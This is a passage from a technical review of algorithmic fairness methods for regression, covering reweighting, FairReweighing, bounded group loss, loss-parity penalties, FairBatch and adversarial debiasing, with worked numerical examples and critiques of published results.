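where MSE(a, b) is the mean squared error for group a in bin b. Squared error doesn't distinguish predictions that are too high from ones that are too low. If a model predicts $5,000 too little for every woman in the top quartile and $5,000 too much for every man, the two errors are equal, but the women are clearly worse off.

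Even in classification, balanced data do not guarantee a fair model. Han and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to label tweets as happy or sad, varying the share of African American English among the happy tweets. The model trained on an even split was less fair than one trained with a 40% share. Uneven counts are only one source of unfairness, and a pretrained representation may, for example, capture one dialect better than another.

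### How many bins?

Reweighting makes the protected attribute independent of the bin, but the groups' target values can still differ within each bin. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and each group's salaries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000, averaging $50,000 for men and $60,000 for women. After reweighting by quartile, the weighted averages still differ by about $1,400. Most of this difference comes from the top and bottom quartiles, which have no outer limit. In each of them, women still earn about $2,300 more than men on average. Reweighting by decile reduces the overall difference to about $400. An auditor who checks fairness using the same quartiles will miss the differences within them.

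Narrower bins contain fewer examples. The Facebook dataset has 2,883 posts, and five-fold cross-validation leaves about 2,300 for training each time. With two groups, each cell averages about 290 posts for quartiles and 115 for deciles. The smallest cells matter most because their examples get the largest weights. If 2,300 people had the salaries in the bell-curve example, about 120 men would be in the top quartile, each with a weight of 2.4, but only about 30 would be in the top decile, each with a weight of 3.8.

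Han and colleagues used four bins for the Facebook posts. Ten equal-sized bins might not have been possible, because the ratings take only seventeen values. If a fifth of the posts had the same score, for example, making ten such bins would require putting posts with identical scores into different bins.

Additional protected attributes make the cells smaller still. Two genders, four ethnic groups and three age brackets give 24 groups, or 96 cells with quartiles, so the 2,300 posts would average 24 per cell. Han and colleagues warn that resampling and reweighting may be poor choices in such cases, because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

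### Weights without bins

Xi and Yu object that binning requires someone to choose the bin boundaries. Their method, FairReweighing, keeps the weight P(a)P(y)/P(a, y) but replaces the counts with density estimates, so it also works when the protected attribute is continuous.

They estimate the densities in two ways. One counts the examples within a fixed radius of each point. The other, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve on every example and adds the curves up. Either way, a person's weight depends on the people closest to them, and there are no bin edges where it jumps. In their experiments with a binary attribute and a yes-or-no target, the weights gave the same results as the original classification method.

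The trade-off between wide and narrow bins remains. A large radius or a wide bell curve blurs real differences between the groups, just as wide bins do, while a small radius or a narrow curve leaves few examples to estimate from. Xi and Yu chose a radius of 0.5 and a bandwidth of 0.2 by cross-validation.

They prove that a model trained with these weights satisfies equalized odds on its training data if the features X are independent of A given Y. Under this assumption, the weighted data have the distribution P(a)P(x, y), so A is independent of the features and the target. A model fitted to these data therefore learns to predict from X alone, and X carries no information about A beyond what Y does.

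But under this assumption, deleting the protected attribute from the inputs would give the same guarantee without any weights, so the proposition covers the case where the method is least needed.

Fortunately, the method can also work when the assumption fails, as it does in the earlier Gaussian example, where X = A + E₁ and Y = X + E₂. The weights make A and Y independent, with variances 1 and 3, but leave the distribution of X given A and Y unchanged: X = (A + Y)/2 plus noise with variance 1/2. Fitting Y by least squares with coefficients β_X and β_A then means solving

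1.5β_X + 0.5β_A = 1.5
0.5β_X + β_A = 0

The solution is β_X = 1.2 and β_A = −0.6, which gives 1.2(X − A/2), the same predictor that satisfied equalized odds earlier.

The same reasoning works for any jointly normal variables. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every input, including A. Y is also uncorrelated with A in the weighted data, so the prediction is too. For jointly normal variables, this is enough for equalized odds.

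The result depends on the model having A as an input. Without A, the weighted regression has a single coefficient, 1.5/1.5 = 1, so the predictor is X, the same as without weights. In this example, a lender that is not allowed to use a protected attribute at prediction time would gain nothing from reweighting.

The weights can also become extreme. If A is age, a person two standard deviations above average in age and two below average in the target gets a weight of about 190. For two normal variables, the variance of the weights is infinite once their correlation reaches 1/2, and the correlation between age and the target here is 0.58. A few unusual people can then dominate the fit, and density estimates are least reliable for those people.

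### How well FairReweighing did

Xi and Yu first tested the density estimates on 5,000 simulated people, predicting how high each could jump from gender, age and height. Because they had generated the data, they could also compute the weights from the true densities. The average density ratio for gender, which is 1 for a fair model, fell from 1.58 to 1.03 with the true densities and to 1.06 or 1.08 with the estimated ones. Using estimated densities therefore made the model only slightly less fair, although densities are easier to estimate with just two or three variables.

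They then predicted first-year grades for 22,407 law students and crime rates for 1,994 US communities. The protected attribute was race, which for a community meant whether it was mostly white. The table gives the mean squared error (MSE) and the conditional mutual information (CMI), which is zero under equalized odds.

| What the method aims at | Law MSE | Law CMI | Crime MSE | Crime CMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
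| Accuracy only | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.191 |
| Similar predictions for similar people | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| Demographic parity | 0.075 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.046 |
| Pairwise ranking accuracy | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.065 |
| Equalized odds (FairReweighing, radius) | 0.074 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Equalized odds (FairReweighing, kernel) | 0.079 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

FairReweighing had the lowest CMI on both datasets, with an error close to that of the methods it was compared with. Its lead is unsurprising because, as Xi and Yu acknowledge, none of those methods, which come from Berk and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues, and Narasimhan and colleagues, optimises equalized odds. On the crime data, the demographic parity method still removed 76% of the CMI, compared with 88% for FairReweighing. Tang and Zhang's neural networks, which penalise dependence on the protected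 attribute given the target, would have been a closer comparison.

On the law data, the radius version has a higher MSE than the untreated model but also a higher R² (0.543 compared with 0.526). R² is the share of the target's variance that a model explains, so on the same test data it must fall when the MSE rises. Small differences in accuracy therefore mean little here. The fairness scores may also depend on the choice of auxiliary classifier, the weakness that Almajed and colleagues found in density ratios.

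FairReweighing can also handle several continuous attributes at once. When Xi and Yu balanced the crime data by the percentages of Black, white and Asian residents together, the kernel version cut the unfairness score from 0.201 to 0.022 for the Black percentage and from 0.274 to 0.022 for the white percentage. The score for the Asian percentage was already 0.002 and did not change. The MSE rose from 0.020 to 0.027, a larger increase than when they balanced only one attribute.

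There is little evidence on how well the method works with deep networks. Xi and Yu trained one to predict attractiveness ratings for 5,500 photographs of faces, but its predictions were close to satisfying equalized odds before reweighting, so the method had little to improve.

### An apparent misprint in the fairness score

For a continuous attribute, Xi and Yu measure fairness with two linear regressions that predict the attribute. Their formula compares a regression on both the true target and the prediction with a regression on the true target alone. But their equations for computing the score fit the smaller regression on the *prediction* alone. As printed, the score would measure how much the true target reveals about the attribute once one knows the prediction, which is a different fairness criterion called sufficiency.

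Judging by the published scores, the mistake is probably only in the text. An ordinary linear regression with gender and age among its inputs leaves errors that are uncorrelated with both. Once the prediction is known, the true target therefore adds nothing to a linear guess at gender or age, so the printed version of the score would be close to zero even without debiasing. The untreated model in the jumping simulation had both inputs, yet Xi and Yu report scores of 0.089 for gender and 0.124 for age. Their code probably used the true target, as the formula requires, but anyone who reimplements the score from the printed equations will measure the wrong thing.

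### A grid on the predictions

Agarwal and colleagues divide the predictions into bins instead of the target. Their method enforces demographic parity, so it doesn't need to group people with similar targets.

One method scales the targets and predictions to run from 0 to 1 and chooses N evenly spaced thresholds, z = 1/N, 2/N, …, 1. At each threshold, the regression model f defines a classifier that outputs 1 if f(x) ≥ z and 0 otherwise. Demographic parity requires each group's share of 1s to be within a chosen tolerance of the overall share at every threshold.

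The regression loss ℓ also has to become a classification loss. If a person's true value is y, the cost of outputting 1 instead of 0 at threshold z is

c(y, z) = N[ℓ(y, z + 1/(2N)) − ℓ(y, z − 1/(2N))]

This is N times the change in the loss when the prediction moves up across the threshold z. For the squared loss ℓ(y, u) = (y − u)²/2, it simplifies to z − y. If the true value y is 0.6, outputting 1 changes the scaled loss by −0.1 at a threshold of 0.5 and by +0.2 at 0.8. The total scaled loss is lowest when the output is 1 at thresholds below 0.6 and 0 at those above, which corresponds to a prediction of about 0.6.

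The result is a cost-sensitive classification problem, where every example has its own penalty for each answer. To enforce parity, the algorithm adjusts these penalties for each group at each threshold. If too few women have predictions of at least 0.7, it lowers the penalty for outputting 1 for women at that threshold. The algorithm then refits the model, updates the adjustments and repeats. The final predictor chooses at random among the fitted models.

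A finer grid of thresholds doesn't create small cells the way splitting the target into more bins does, because each share is computed over the whole group. For example, the share of women with predictions above 0.7 uses every woman in the data. Agarwal and colleagues could therefore use 40 thresholds with only about 1,000 training communities. Extending the approach to equalized odds would create small cells again, because the shares would have to be computed among people with the same true value.

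The grid makes the classification problem larger because each person appears once per threshold. With 2,000 people and 40 thresholds, there are 80,000 examples. A faster version combines each person's costs into a single adjusted target and fits the model to these targets by ordinary least squares. This version is a heuristic, but it did about as well in most of the experiments.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that rounding adds at most 1/N to the loss of the best fair predictor, not counting the error from learning on a finite sample. With 40 thresholds, the bound is 0.025, which is too loose to be informative for the crime data. The untreated linear model in Xi and Yu's experiments had a mean squared error of 0.020 on that data, or a loss of 0.010 on this scale. Rounding probably adds much less to the loss than the bound allows, but experiments are needed to confirm this.

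In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments on income, law school and crime data, the method greatly reduced violations of demographic parity, with little loss in accuracy except on the crime data. On the law and crime data, it did at least as well as a linear model whose predictions were uncorrelated with race. On the income data, a method that enforced parity at only one cutoff did slightly better, even though the test measured parity at every cutoff. They attribute this to the limitations of their faster heuristics.

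### Classification or regression?

Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *General procedure to measure fairness in regression problems*, compared the fairness of classification and regression on 11 datasets, six with continuous targets and five with ordered categories. They measured demographic parity as the difference between two groups' shares of favourable predictions.

The choice of cutoff mattered a good deal. One dataset records how recently people last used cocaine, on a scale from 0 (never) to 6 (yesterday). The difference between men and women was 0.05 with a cutoff at the mean, 0.10 with one that marks use in the past year, and 0.18 with one that marks any use. These cutoffs measure different things, so there is no reason to expect the same result. The figures also come from a single run of a decision tree for each dataset.

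Suárez Ferreira and colleagues also report that k-means, an algorithm that splits the targets into two clusters, often reversed which group had the advantage. This may be an artefact, because k-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily and may have swapped the labels for favourable and unfavourable. In the cocaine data, the difference between the groups was 0.05 with k-means and −0.05 with a cutoff at the mean. The difference also changed sign but not size in the data on obesity and student grades.

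The main comparison used two models, one trained to predict the yes-or-no label and the other to predict the number, with the cutoff applied to the second model's predictions. Demographic parity did not differ significantly between the two approaches across the datasets. With linear models, the two approaches were within 0.02 of each other on eight of the 11 datasets. The largest discrepancy, −0.30 for classification and −0.50 for regression, came from a dataset of only 70 older adults. Eleven datasets are too few to rule out a modest difference, but the linear results give little sign of a consistent one.

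The results for decision trees are much less trustworthy. The regression trees have a mean squared error of 0.000 on eight of the datasets, including crime rates and student grades. A tree can achieve this on its training data by memorising every example, but is very unlikely to do so on new data. If the scores do come from the training data, the trees' predictions are copies of the true targets, and their measured unfairness is the unfairness already present in those targets.

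Suárez Ferreira and colleagues also tuned decision trees for both accuracy and fairness. Classification trees offered better trade-offs on yes-or-no decisions. On continuous predictions, regression trees had lower errors, but classification trees could be fairer. They used a classification tree's estimated probability of the favourable label as its continuous prediction. The probability that someone earns over $50,000 is not an estimate of their salary, so the classification trees were bound to have large errors.

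## Equalising prediction error between groups

Reweighting sets everyone's weight before training begins, so the weights can't respond to the errors the model goes on to make. Other group-based methods measure each group's error during training and act on the difference. Most of them aim for *loss parity*, which holds when prediction error, measured by a chosen loss ℓ, is the same for every group. There are two versions of this demand, and a third demand that replaces equality with a limit:

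- Overall parity requires E[ℓ(Y, Ŷ) | A = a] to be equal for all groups a.
- Parity within bins requires equal average losses among people whose true values fall in the same bin, for every bin.
- Bounded group loss, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed for regression, requires E[ℓ(Y, Ŷ) | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a, where ζ is a ceiling chosen in advance.

Overall parity and bounded group loss average the error over everyone in a group, so they avoid the repeated-value problem. But overall parity can conflict with parity within bins. Suppose a model's mean squared error is 1 for low salaries and 4 for high ones, for both women and men. If 20% of women and 60% of men have high salaries, the overall error is 1.6 for women and 2.8 for men. Overall error can also differ between groups under equalized odds, which only guarantees equal errors at each true value.

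### When equality makes people worse off

Suppose a health insurer predicts patients' annual costs in thousands of dollars. Costs vary around the best possible prediction with a variance of 1 for younger patients and 4 for older ones, because older patients have more unforeseeable illnesses. The best predictor then has mean squared errors of 1 and 4. No predictor can get below 4 for older patients, so equalising the errors requires raising the error for younger patients, for instance by adding $1,732 to each of their predictions, which doesn't make predictions for older patients any more accurate.

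Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves a general version of this for any non-negative loss. Let L* be the lowest attainable loss for one group, and let r be the other group's loss divided by this group's loss. If r is at most 1, the overall loss is at least r·L*. In the insurance example, parity (r = 1) therefore means an overall error of at least 4, compared with 2.5 for the best predictor if the groups are equally large. The bound is loose away from parity, and at the best predictor's ratio of r = 1/4 it is only 1.

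With more groups, narrowing the gap in error can harm one group without helping any other. *M²FGB* (Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2025) gives an example with four groups, whose errors are e₁ < e₂ < e₃ < e₄, and measures unfairness as e₄ − e₁. Raising e₁ slightly, with the other errors unchanged, lowers this measure.

Equalising error makes more sense when a single model has to serve groups that need different models, as is common in practice. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) notes that in the United States, the usual reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules out separate lending models for different groups.

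Suppose the insurer predicts costs (measured from their average) as θx, where x is a health score with mean 0 and variance 1. If the true slope for a group is β, the group's error is its noise variance plus (θ − β)². The table shows two cases, both with groups of equal size and noise variances of 1 and 4, as before.

| True slopes (younger, older) | Fitted slope θ | Error, younger | Error, older | What the fit achieves |
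|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Lowest average error |
| 1 and 3 | 2.75 | 4.06 | 4.06 | Equal errors |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Lowest error for older patients |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 4.25 | Lowest average error |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Lowest error for older patients |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | Equal errors |

With true slopes of 1 and 3, parity is a trade-off, because it improves predictions for older patients partly by worsening them for younger patients. With true slopes of 1 and 2, parity requires a slope steeper than either group's, and predictions for both groups are worse than at θ = 2.

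A lemma by Fallah and colleagues distinguishes these cases. Parity involves a real trade-off between the groups if the difference in noise variance is no larger than the extra error that the less noisy group suffers under the other group's best model. The difference here is 3. The extra error is (3 − 1)² = 4 in one case, which meets the condition, and (2 − 1)² = 1 in the other, which does not. The condition always holds when the noise variances are equal.

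### A ceiling on every group's error

Bounded group loss does not require making predictions worse for one group just to match another. If the insurer can predict separately for each age group, any ceiling of 4 or more leaves the error for younger patients at 1. Agarwal and colleagues favour it for this reason, arguing that requiring equal losses artificially lowers performance to match the group that is hardest to predict.

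A ceiling below 4 is impossible to meet, and their algorithm reports this instead of returning a model. They suggest treating such a failure as a sign that the group needs more data or more informative features. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the ceiling, and a high one allows large differences in error between groups that all fall below it.

The method turns the constraint into ordinary weighted training. For given multipliers λ_a ≥ 0, one per group, it minimises

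(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) + Σ_a (λ_a/n_a) Σ_{i in a} ℓ(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

where n is the number of people and n_a the number in group a. Each person in group a therefore has a weight of 1/n + λ_a/n_a. The algorithm fits a model, increases the multipliers of groups above the ceiling relative to the others, and refits until the solution is close to optimal.

In the insurer example, the true slopes are 1 and 3 and the ceiling is 4.25. A multiplier of 1 for older patients gives them three times the weight of younger ones. The fitted slope is then (1 + 3 × 3)/4 = 2.5, and the errors are 3.25 and 4.25.

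As in Agarwal and colleagues' method for demographic parity, each prediction comes from a model chosen at random among the fitted ones, so applicants with identical records can get different predictions. For squared error, averaging the models' predictions avoids this and never raises any group's error. In their experiments, they tested only demographic parity.

Min-max fairness means minimising the loss of the worst-off group. Pereira and colleagues restate a theorem that no group has a higher loss under the min-max solution than under any predictor that gives all groups equal losses. If an equal-loss predictor gives every group a loss of L, the worst loss under the min-max solution is at most L, so every group's loss is at most L. For example, with true slopes of 1 and 2, the min-max fit is θ = 2, which gives errors of 2 and 4, whereas requiring equal errors gives 5 and 5.

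Once the worst-off group has reached its lowest attainable error, min-max fairness does not reward better predictions for the other groups. Pereira and colleagues therefore minimise (1 − λ) times the average loss plus λ times the worst group's loss. They use this objective in gradient boosting, which adds small models, usually decision trees, one at a time to correct the remaining errors.

*FairMT* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) aims for the same one-sided effect with a penalty. It penalises the square of the largest gap between any group's error and that of the best-served group. With two groups, however, this is the squared difference between their errors, which also shrinks when the best-served group's error rises. The penalty is one-sided only if training treats the best-served group's error as a fixed target.

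Hu and colleagues also argue that narrowing error gaps brings predictions closer to demographic parity and equalized odds. This may often happen, but narrowing the gaps doesn't guarantee it, because a perfect predictor has zero error in every group and still violates demographic parity whenever the groups' true outcomes differ.

Another response to unequal noise is to compare each group's error with the lowest error attainable for that group. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) measures how much a model improves on a simple baseline for each group, as a share of the best possible improvement, and maximises the smallest share. In linear regression with one standardised feature and a baseline of zero, a group's share is 1 − (θ − β)²/β², where θ is the model's coefficient and β is the optimal coefficient for that group, so the share does not depend on the noise variance.

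This can favour a different group from loss parity. With slopes of 1 and 3, the solution is θ = 1.5, where each group gets 75% of its attainable improvement. The errors are then 1.25 for younger patients and 6.25 for older ones, a wider gap than under ordinary least squares. There is more predictable variation among older patients, so the same error in slope removes a smaller share of their attainable improvement.

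### Which gap to measure

Researchers usually report the difference between groups in mean squared error, its square root or mean absolute error. Another measure is the Pearson gap, the difference between groups in the correlation of predictions with true values. A constant shift in one group's predictions, like the $5,000 underprediction of women's salaries in the earlier example, does not change this gap, and the gap can be nonzero when the groups' errors are equal.

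Suppose the best predictor has a mean squared error of 1 in each of two groups, whose targets have variances of 4 and 2. The variance of its predictions is the target variance minus the error, which gives 3 and 1. The Pearson correlations between predictions and targets are then √(3/4) ≈ 0.87 and √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, a gap of 0.16 even though the errors are equal. Correlation measures error relative to the spread of the targets, so a group whose targets vary less has a lower correlation for the same error.

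Squared error detects a constant shift in predictions. Lowering every woman's prediction by one point adds 1 to women's mean squared error if their errors previously averaged zero. Finding the direction of the shift requires the average of y − ŷ in each group.

The measured gap between two groups also depends on whether one subtracts their errors or divides them. Errors of 1 and 4 differ by 3 and have a ratio of 4, while their square roots differ by 1 and have a ratio of 2. Than prefers ratios because they don't depend on the units of the target. But the ratio of two negligible errors can be very large, so Than also proposes a floor on the denominator, below which relative differences are ignored.

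These gaps mean little without the overall accuracy. Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* that predicting one constant for everybody achieves perfect loss parity if two groups' targets have the same mean and variance. Similarly, when Han and colleagues predicted arousal, the emotional intensity of Facebook posts, a downsampled model with zero correlation had a smaller gap in root mean squared error than the untreated model (0.05 compared with 0.09).

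### Penalising differences in loss

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, introduced two penalties for classifiers that Han and colleagues later adapted to regression. The adaptation replaces classes with the quantile bins of the proxy labels, and cross-entropy with squared error. The first penalty, EO_CLA, compares each group's error with the average error in the same bin:

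MSE + λ Σ_b Σ_a |MSE(a, b) − MSE(b)|

In classification, Shen and colleagues justify this penalty by the link between cross-entropy and the true positive rate, which also supports reweighting. On tweets labelled happy or sad, the penalty cut the typical gap in true positive rates between two dialects from 40.2 to 10.8 percentage points, while reweighting cut it to 14.7. Squared error lacks that link, so the regression version is designed only to achieve parity within bins, which is weaker than equalized odds.

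The other penalty, EO_GLB, compares the error in each cell (a combination of bin and group) with the overall error, so MSE replaces MSE(b) in the formula. Shen and colleagues wanted classifiers to perform equally well on rare and common classes, which is a strange goal for a continuous target.

Suppose the target and prediction are jointly normal, the target has a variance of 1, and the best predictor explains half of that variance. Good predictions are less extreme than the true values, so the mean squared error is about 0.71 in the top and bottom quartiles of the target and 0.29 in the middle two. EO_GLB penalises this difference even if the groups are identical. Doubling every prediction's distance from the average would equalise the errors, but it would also raise the overall error from 0.5 to 1, which is no better than predicting the average for everyone.

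### Negative weights

With two groups, EO_CLA changes the weight of each cell, meaning one group in one bin. An ordinary average weights each cell by its share of the data. In each bin, the penalty adds λ to the weight of the group with the larger error and subtracts λ from the other's. If λ exceeds the share of the cell with the smaller error, that cell's weight becomes negative, and increasing that group's error lowers the training loss. The loss can't fall without limit, because the penalty's signs swap once that group's error becomes the larger one.

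Han and colleagues present negative weights as a way to reduce bias aggressively. In the insurance example with slopes of 1 and 2, negative weights lead to the fit that harms both groups. If all patients are in one bin, the penalty gives younger patients a weight of 0.5 − λ and older patients 0.5 + λ, so the fitted slope is 1.5 + λ until it reaches 3. As λ rises to 0.5, the error falls for older patients and rises for younger patients. Above 0.5, the younger patients' weight is negative and both groups' errors grow until they are equal at 5, when λ = 1.5.

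*FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) instead changes how often each cell appears in training. Neural networks usually learn from small random batches of examples. FairBatch starts with ordinary random sampling and compares the groups' losses after each pass through the data. It then slightly raises the sampling rate of the group with the larger loss and lowers the other group's by the same amount, so each bin's total share stays fixed. If there are several bins, it adjusts only the one where the groups' losses differ most.

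Roh and colleagues prove that with a single pair of losses, and under mild conditions on their shape, FairBatch converges to within one step of the sampling rate with the smallest gap. With slopes of 1 and 3, that means drawing seven-eighths of the examples from older patients. With slopes of 1 and 2, FairBatch would stop at θ = 2, with errors of 2 and 4, because a sampling rate can't fall below zero.

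Shen and colleagues consider the unbounded range of their weights an advantage over FairBatch because it allows more flexibility in trading accuracy for fairness. In this example, FairBatch's bound protects both groups, but only partly, because younger patients have dropped out of the training data by the time the weights reach it.

### Too few examples per cell

EO_CLA and EO_GLB have to estimate the error in every cell from each batch. Han and colleagues used batches of 64 posts, so their four bins and two genders made eight cells averaging eight posts each. Ten bins would have given 20 cells averaging about three posts each.

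Such estimates are mostly noise. If the errors are normal with a true mean squared error of 1 in both groups, the estimates from two cells of eight posts will differ by about 0.55 on average by chance. With three posts per cell, they will differ by about 0.85. The extra weight then goes to whichever group happened to have the larger error in that batch. This noise affects FairBatch less if it measures losses over the whole training set, where the cells are much larger.

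The value of λ above which some weights become negative also falls as the number of cells grows. With four bins, a typical cell has one-eighth of the batch, so the threshold is 0.125. With ten bins, a typical cell has one-twentieth, and the threshold drops to 0.05. Han and colleagues searched λ from 0.001 to 10.

Some batches will have empty cells, and the average error in an empty cell is undefined. A cell with 2% of the data is missing from about 27% of batches of 64, and with 20 equally common cells, more than half of all batches lack at least one. Han and colleagues report that FairBatch stopped with an error on a dataset of biographies when a batch contained nobody from a small cell. Hu and colleagues prevent this crash by leaving absent groups out of the comparison, but the penalty then protects the smallest groups least because they are absent most often.

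### Why groups' errors differ

Prediction errors can differ between groups even when the data are equally good for both. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) studies linear regression with unlimited data. The true features determine the target exactly, but the model's inputs are those features plus random noise, which has the same distribution for everyone. This noise makes least squares shrink predictions towards the overall average, which affects the groups differently.

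If the groups' averages differ, the shrinkage produces systematic errors. Suppose the average salary is $50,000 in one group and $60,000 in the other, and noise accounts for 20% of the variance in the single feature that the model uses. Predictions then shrink 20% toward the overall average, so the model underpredicts the higher-paid group relative to the lower-paid one by $2,000 on average.

When a feature is measured with noise, a linear regression fitted to all groups has different mean squared errors for groups whose true feature values have different variances. Suppose two equally large groups have the same average, true feature variances of 1 and 3, a target equal to the true feature, and measurement noise with a variance of 1. The fitted slope is 2/3, and the mean squared errors are 0.56 and 0.78. More samples would not reduce this gap, but measuring the feature more precisely would.

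Including the group as an input removes the difference in average errors. However, Khani and Liang point out that two people with the same true features then get different predictions because of their group. In their experiments on real data, adding noise widened the gaps for crime rates and school grades, but did not change the gap in the law school data, where the groups had similar averages and spreads.

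Limited data are another source of disparity. Fallah and colleagues show that estimation error can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even when it barely changes the overall loss. They recommend collecting similar amounts of data from each group when the groups need very different models and little is known about the distribution of their features. That advice can hold even if one group matters more to the decision-maker.

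Chi and colleagues offer a more general analysis, with one bound on the groups' total error and another on the gap between them. Let D_Y be the average gap between the groups' true values at equal ranks (the Wasserstein distance), and let D_Ŷ be the same for their predictions. If D_Y is at least as large as D_Ŷ, then

MSE₀ + MSE₁ ≥ ½(D_Y − D_Ŷ)²

This bound limits how accurate a model can be under demographic parity, where D_Ŷ = 0. The bound is tight if the two groups are the same size and their salaries differ by the same amount at every rank, because applying the earlier rank-by-rank adjustment to a perfect predictor then gives a total error equal to the bound.

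When true values and predictions lie between −M and M, the bound on the gap has two terms. One is 8M² times the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of true values, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The other is 3M times the average difference between the groups' mean predictions at the same true value.

As printed, this bound is wrong because equal means can hide different spreads, which is the objection Steinberg and colleagues raised to comparing averages. Suppose everyone's true value is 0, and a model predicts 0 for every man but +1 for half of women and −1 for the other half. Both terms of the bound are zero, but the mean squared error is 0 for men and 1 for women. The bound needs to compare whole distributions of predictions at each true value. Even then it would often be uninformative, since no squared error can exceed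 4M², and the outcome term alone reaches 4M² once the total variation distance is 1/2.

Chi and colleagues also conclude that accuracy disparity is inevitable when the distribution of outcomes differs between groups. This doesn't follow from an upper bound, and a perfect predictor is a counterexample because its error is zero in every group.

The error in the theorem doesn't undermine their two algorithms, which are designed to match whole distributions. Both train a representation to carry no information about the group beyond what the true target reveals. CENet uses an adversary that takes both the representation and the target as input, while WassersteinNet minimises a Wasserstein distance between the groups. If either fully succeeds, the predictions satisfy equalized odds. The groups' overall errors can still differ if their true outcomes do, as in the example of high and low salaries.

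They tested both on five datasets and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Three datasets had numeric targets, which were crime rates, law school grades and medical insurance costs. The other two, UCI Adult and COMPAS, had yes-or-no outcomes, which they treated as numbers. Their methods reduced the error gap further than bounded group loss or a limit on the correlation between predictions and the protected attribute. This comparison favours their methods because bounded group loss isn't designed to narrow the gap, though it did so to some extent.

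On the law school data, the smaller gap came with a large loss of accuracy. Chi and colleagues suspect that the features are much noisier for one group than for the other. If so, equalising the groups' errors means discarding information about the group that is easier to predict, as it did for the insurer.

WassersteinNet was more reliable than CENet. CENet's training was unstable, and it sometimes failed to reduce the gap on the Adult, crime and insurance data. On Adult and crime, it could also make the predictions noticeably less accurate.

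## Adversarial training with a continuous target

CENet, the less stable of Chi and colleagues' two algorithms, is one of many adversarial methods. In these methods, the main model, or predictor, learns to estimate the target while preventing a second model, the adversary, from inferring the protected attribute from the predictor's output. If even a good adversary does no better with that output than without it, the output contains no information about the attribute.

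Adversarial training does not require counting people who share the same true outcome, so it can be used on salaries recorded to the dollar. The kind of fairness it targets depends on the adversary's inputs and the loss the adversary minimises.

### The training loop

Let W be the predictor's weights and L_P its loss, which for regression is usually the mean squared error. Let U be the adversary's weights and L_A its loss, typically cross-entropy for gender and squared error for age. Training repeats four steps on small batches of examples:

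1. The predictor computes an output for each person.
2. The adversary takes that output, sometimes together with the true target, and estimates each person's protected attribute.
3. The adversary's weights U take a small step that lowers L_A.
4. The predictor's weights W take a small step meant to lower L_P and raise L_A.

The simplest rule for the last step is to lower L_P − λL_A, where λ sets how much fairness counts. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, use a more careful rule. They move W in the direction opposite to

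∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

The gradients ∇L_P and ∇L_A point in the directions in which changing W increases each loss fastest. The term proj(∇L_P) is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A, and the positive number α sets how strongly the update works against the adversary.

Suppose the predictor has two weights, with ∇L_P = (3, 4), ∇L_A = (2, 0) and α = 1. Without the projection term, the expression is (3, 4) − (2, 0) = (1, 4). A step of size η in the opposite direction lowers the prediction loss by about 19η, but it lowers the adversary's loss by about 2η, so the attribute becomes easier to predict from the model's output. The projection term subtracts (3, 0), which gives (−2, 4). The prediction loss then falls by only about 10η, and the adversary's loss rises by about 4η.

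For small steps, the projected update always raises the adversary's loss unless ∇L_A is zero, so it cannot stop where ∇L_A is nonzero. The simpler rule of lowering L_P − λL_A can stop at such a point if a gain in accuracy exactly balances a loss of fairness there.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if both models converge, access to the prediction does not improve the adversary's performance. The proof assumes that L_A is convex in U and concave in W, and they acknowledge that most neural networks violate this.

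### What the adversary reads

In the standard version that Han and colleagues tested, the adversary receives the representation h but not the true target, so only the predictor's loss has to change for regression. If the method fully succeeds, h and any prediction computed from it are independent of the protected attribute, which is demographic parity rather than equal opportunity.

In Zhang and colleagues' design, the adversary receives the prediction instead. If it receives only the prediction, the training goal is again demographic parity, but if it also receives the true target, the goal is equalized odds. The true target already contains some information about the attribute, so the predictor can only avoid adding more. With cross-entropy loss, access to the prediction can lower an ideal adversary's loss by at most the conditional mutual information I(Ŷ; A | Y), which Steinberg and colleagues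 estimated with two classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues extend this argument to continuous targets and attributes by replacing probabilities with probability densities. Their version for equal opportunity is harder to extend because it trains the adversary only on people with one particular true outcome, and exact values of a continuous outcome rarely repeat.

The earlier Gaussian example shows how much the choice of design matters. In that example, A is standardised age, the feature is X = A + E₁ and the target is Y = X + E₂, where A, E₁ and E₂ are independent standard normal variables. For each adversary, the table gives the most accurate predictor whose output does not improve that adversary's performance, assuming the model has both X and A as inputs.

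| What the adversary reads | Predictor | Mean squared error | Correlation with A | Correlation with A given Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | X | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Prediction only | X − A | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Prediction and true target | 1.2(X − A/2) | 1.2 | 0.45 | 0 |

Training against the adversary that ignores the target doubles the error and reverses the direction of the equalized odds violation, which stays exactly the same size. Among people with the same true outcome, older people got higher predictions before this training and lower ones after it. If the predictor doesn't take A as an input, it would have to give everyone the same prediction to defeat either adversary completely.

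Zhang and colleagues observed the same kind of correction in a simulated classification task. In an ordinary model, the protected attribute had a weight of +0.7. After training against an adversary that received only the prediction, the weight was −0.6, which cancelled the information about the attribute in the other input.

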